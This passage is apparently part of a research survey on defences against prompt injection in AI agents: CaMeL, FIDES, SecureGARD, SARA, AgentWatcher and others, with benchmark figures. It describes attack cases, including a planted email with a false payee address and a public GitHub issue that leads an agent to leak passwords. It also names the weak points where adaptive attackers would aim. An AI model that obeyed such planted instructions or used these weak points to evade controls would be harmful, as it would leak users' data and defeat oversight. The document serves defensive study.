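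Someone has to decide, for each tool, which sources are acceptable for each argument and who may receive which data. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections, needed its own CaMeL policies and a trust label for each field of each tool's results. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out, partly because their results would have depended on an arbitrary choice among many possible ones. An operator has to make that choice. The shop, for instance, has to decide whether a courier's tracking page is a good enough source for a delivery date, and whether it is also good enough for a new delivery address.

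Rules are easiest to write for tools that do one thing. A payment tool has a recipient and an amount, and most people would agree on which sources may supply them. A shell command can do almost anything, and its effects are often unclear from its text, so there is no obvious argument to write a rule about. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified form of CaMeL as a gate on shell commands and found no measurable gain in security. The result applies only to this adaptation, which lacked CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, but it suggests that coding agents will be among the hardest to protect this way.

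A policy that is too strict makes the agent go back to the user for approval. If the operator labels every web page and email as untrusted and requires trusted recipients, the user must confirm each reply to an address found in an email and soon gets as many prompts as before.

### When outside information should decide

Many tasks require outside text to affect what the agent does. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and tells the agent to enter it on the next page. This instruction is untrusted text, but the agent has to follow it to log in. Similarly, a coding agent asked to set up a project according to its README file has to follow the instructions in that file.

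Some defences look for signs that outside text drove an action, and tend to mistake this kind of work for an attack. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler case, in which the agent needs a fact from outside, not an instruction. A user asks the agent to transfer money to Alice. In one version the user gives Alice's account number, and in the other the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The user authorised the same transfer both times.

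Ahad and colleagues built 24 such pairs and calculated a score that some defences use, which compares how much the user's request and the outside text each support an action. Getting the value from the tool moved the score towards "attack" in all 24 pairs with both scoring models. On average, it moved the score further than replacing Alice with an unauthorised recipient did. A threshold high enough to flag none of the authorised actions caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with one scoring model and 37.5% with the other.

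Complete defences had trouble too. AttriGuard, which reruns the agent with the influence of outside text reduced and checks whether it still proposes the same call, blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. With only 24 cases, that difference could be chance, but AttriGuard clearly didn't separate the two groups well. AgentWatcher, which has a model reason about the text that influenced the agent, flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones when the outside text agreed with the user. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48. In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 60% to 28%.

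These results come from constructed cases and don't show how often such mistakes would happen in normal use. They also don't apply directly to ToolFence or CaMeL, because neither measures influence. ToolFence can handle Alice's account number by naming the banking tool as the permitted source for it. CaMeL can handle it too if its policy treats that tool as trusted. Both designs need a person or a model to decide which sources to allow for each argument.

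Instructions in outside text are harder to handle than facts. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes that outside text may fill in the details of something the user has authorised, but may not add new effects. Another defence, SARA, tries to enforce this distinction. An agent sending the quarterly report to Alice may look up the file name, but may not also send a copy to an address mentioned in the report. The distinction works for the login code, because the user asked to log in. It doesn't settle what the agent may do when the user tells it to follow whatever a document says, a case SARA explicitly excludes. Asking an agent to follow a README file comes close to that case, because the developer usually hasn't read the steps. CaMeL's planning model hasn't read them either, so it can't put them in the plan.

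### FIDES and other early products

Microsoft has added a simpler version of data-flow rules to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The feature, called FIDES, is based on research by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025). Microsoft (2026) announced it on 20 May and calls it experimental.

According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES gives every piece of content one label for trust (trusted or untrusted) and one for secrecy (public, private or user identity, the most sensitive level). Combined content gets the most restrictive label of each kind. The agent runs in its normal loop, but before each tool call a program compares the labels of everything the agent has read with the labels the tool accepts. Developers can also have FIDES hide untrusted text from the main model and pass it to a quarantined one, as CaMeL does.

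Microsoft's example closely resembles the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub. An agent reads a public issue, which FIDES labels untrusted and public. The issue leads the agent to open a file of passwords. FIDES allows this, but from then on it treats everything in the session as private. When the agent tries to post a public comment, FIDES blocks it, because the comment tool accepts only public content. Depending on the settings, FIDES can ask the user for approval instead.

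This closes the leak paths from private repositories to a public one without forbidding the agent to read both. But after checking the four private repositories, the agent couldn't publish its fix for the bug in the public library until the developer approved the pull request. Approval would be required even if the fix contained nothing private, because FIDES doesn't examine what the text reveals. Approving once, when data leaves, is much better than approving every command, but the developer would still need to read the proposed code and notice anything that shouldn't be in it. Microsoft concedes that the approvals are coarse and don't show the user the labels in full detail.

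Labels also spread. Once an untrusted issue enters the session, FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the issue. A long session therefore tends to end up labeled both untrusted and private, and then every public action needs approval.

If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES assumes by default that the tool's output is untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as secure by default, which is true for planted instructions but not for secrets, because private data from an unlabelled tool would count as public and could leak through a public comment.

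As of June 2026, FIDES worked only in Python. Microsoft had also worked with GitHub to add optional labels to GitHub's MCP server. These mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, could enforce rules based on these labels if the user turned on an experimental flag, but only for selected tools from GitHub's server. To connect any other server through Microsoft's labelling program, a developer has to do three things for each tool: describe its output format, write a function that passes labels from its arguments to its results, and write a policy or choose a built-in one. With six servers of twenty tools each, that means repeating the process 120 times. Microsoft suggests inferring cautious labels from the descriptions many tools already have, which would save much of this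 work but cause more refusals.

### Claims of zero successful attacks

SecureGARD, from November 2026, is one of several recent systems with a reported attack success rate of 0%. It translates each tool call into a general action, such as sending a file, and checks whether the facts that the action depends on have been established. In Xiong and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and a planted email gives a false address and claims that somebody has already verified it. Despite this claim, SecureGARD makes the agent wait and look up Dora in the contacts, and it blocks the original call when the two addresses differ.

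No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, ASB or AgentDyn with either of the two main models. The drop in ordinary tasks completed varied a lot. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini completed 67.4% of these tasks without a defence and 58.8% with it. On AgentDyn, Qwen3.8-Flash fell from 73.3% to 26.7%.

Xiong and colleagues also traced 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o mini. In 421 of them, SecureGARD altered at least one tool result before the agent read it. The agent proposed an action in line with the attacker's goal in 38 runs and carried one out in 26. None of those 26 runs completed the attacker's objective, so the benchmark counted them all as failed attacks. Its count of zero successful attacks is correct by its own definition, but it leaves out the actions that the controls let through in those 26 runs. An attacker who could see those runs would know where to try next.

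The attacks behind these claims give no such attacker a chance:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks used | Did they adapt to the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | 0% on AgentDojo, 20–38% on AgentLAB | Six fixed templates; on AgentLAB, texts tuned against another model and then frozen | No |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0% on the adapted AgentDojo | The benchmark's planted instructions | No |
| SecureGARD | 0% on three benchmarks | The benchmarks' official attacks | None reported |
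| SARA | 0.06–0.63% on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Four fixed templates | No |

Several of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks. New attacks can succeed where the fixed ones fail, even if nobody has tuned them. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of the selected original AgentDojo attacks succeeded against a recent model, with or without a defence. On newly written cases, 17.5% succeeded without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL. That was the lowest rate of any defence tested, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL. A filter that removes suspicious text let through 7.5% of the attacks and kept completion at 90%, so an operator whose agent can't do much damage might reasonably prefer the filter.

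CaMeL's zero is better supported than the others because part of it follows from the design. A planted message can't add a step to a plan that the planning model wrote without reading the message, no matter how many times an attacker revises it. An adaptive attacker would instead target the quarantined model's answers, the choice between branches, and anything the policies fail to forbid. Against ToolFence, the obvious target is the model that grants new permissions, which AgentLAB's attacks already fooled some of the time even though they weren't written for it.
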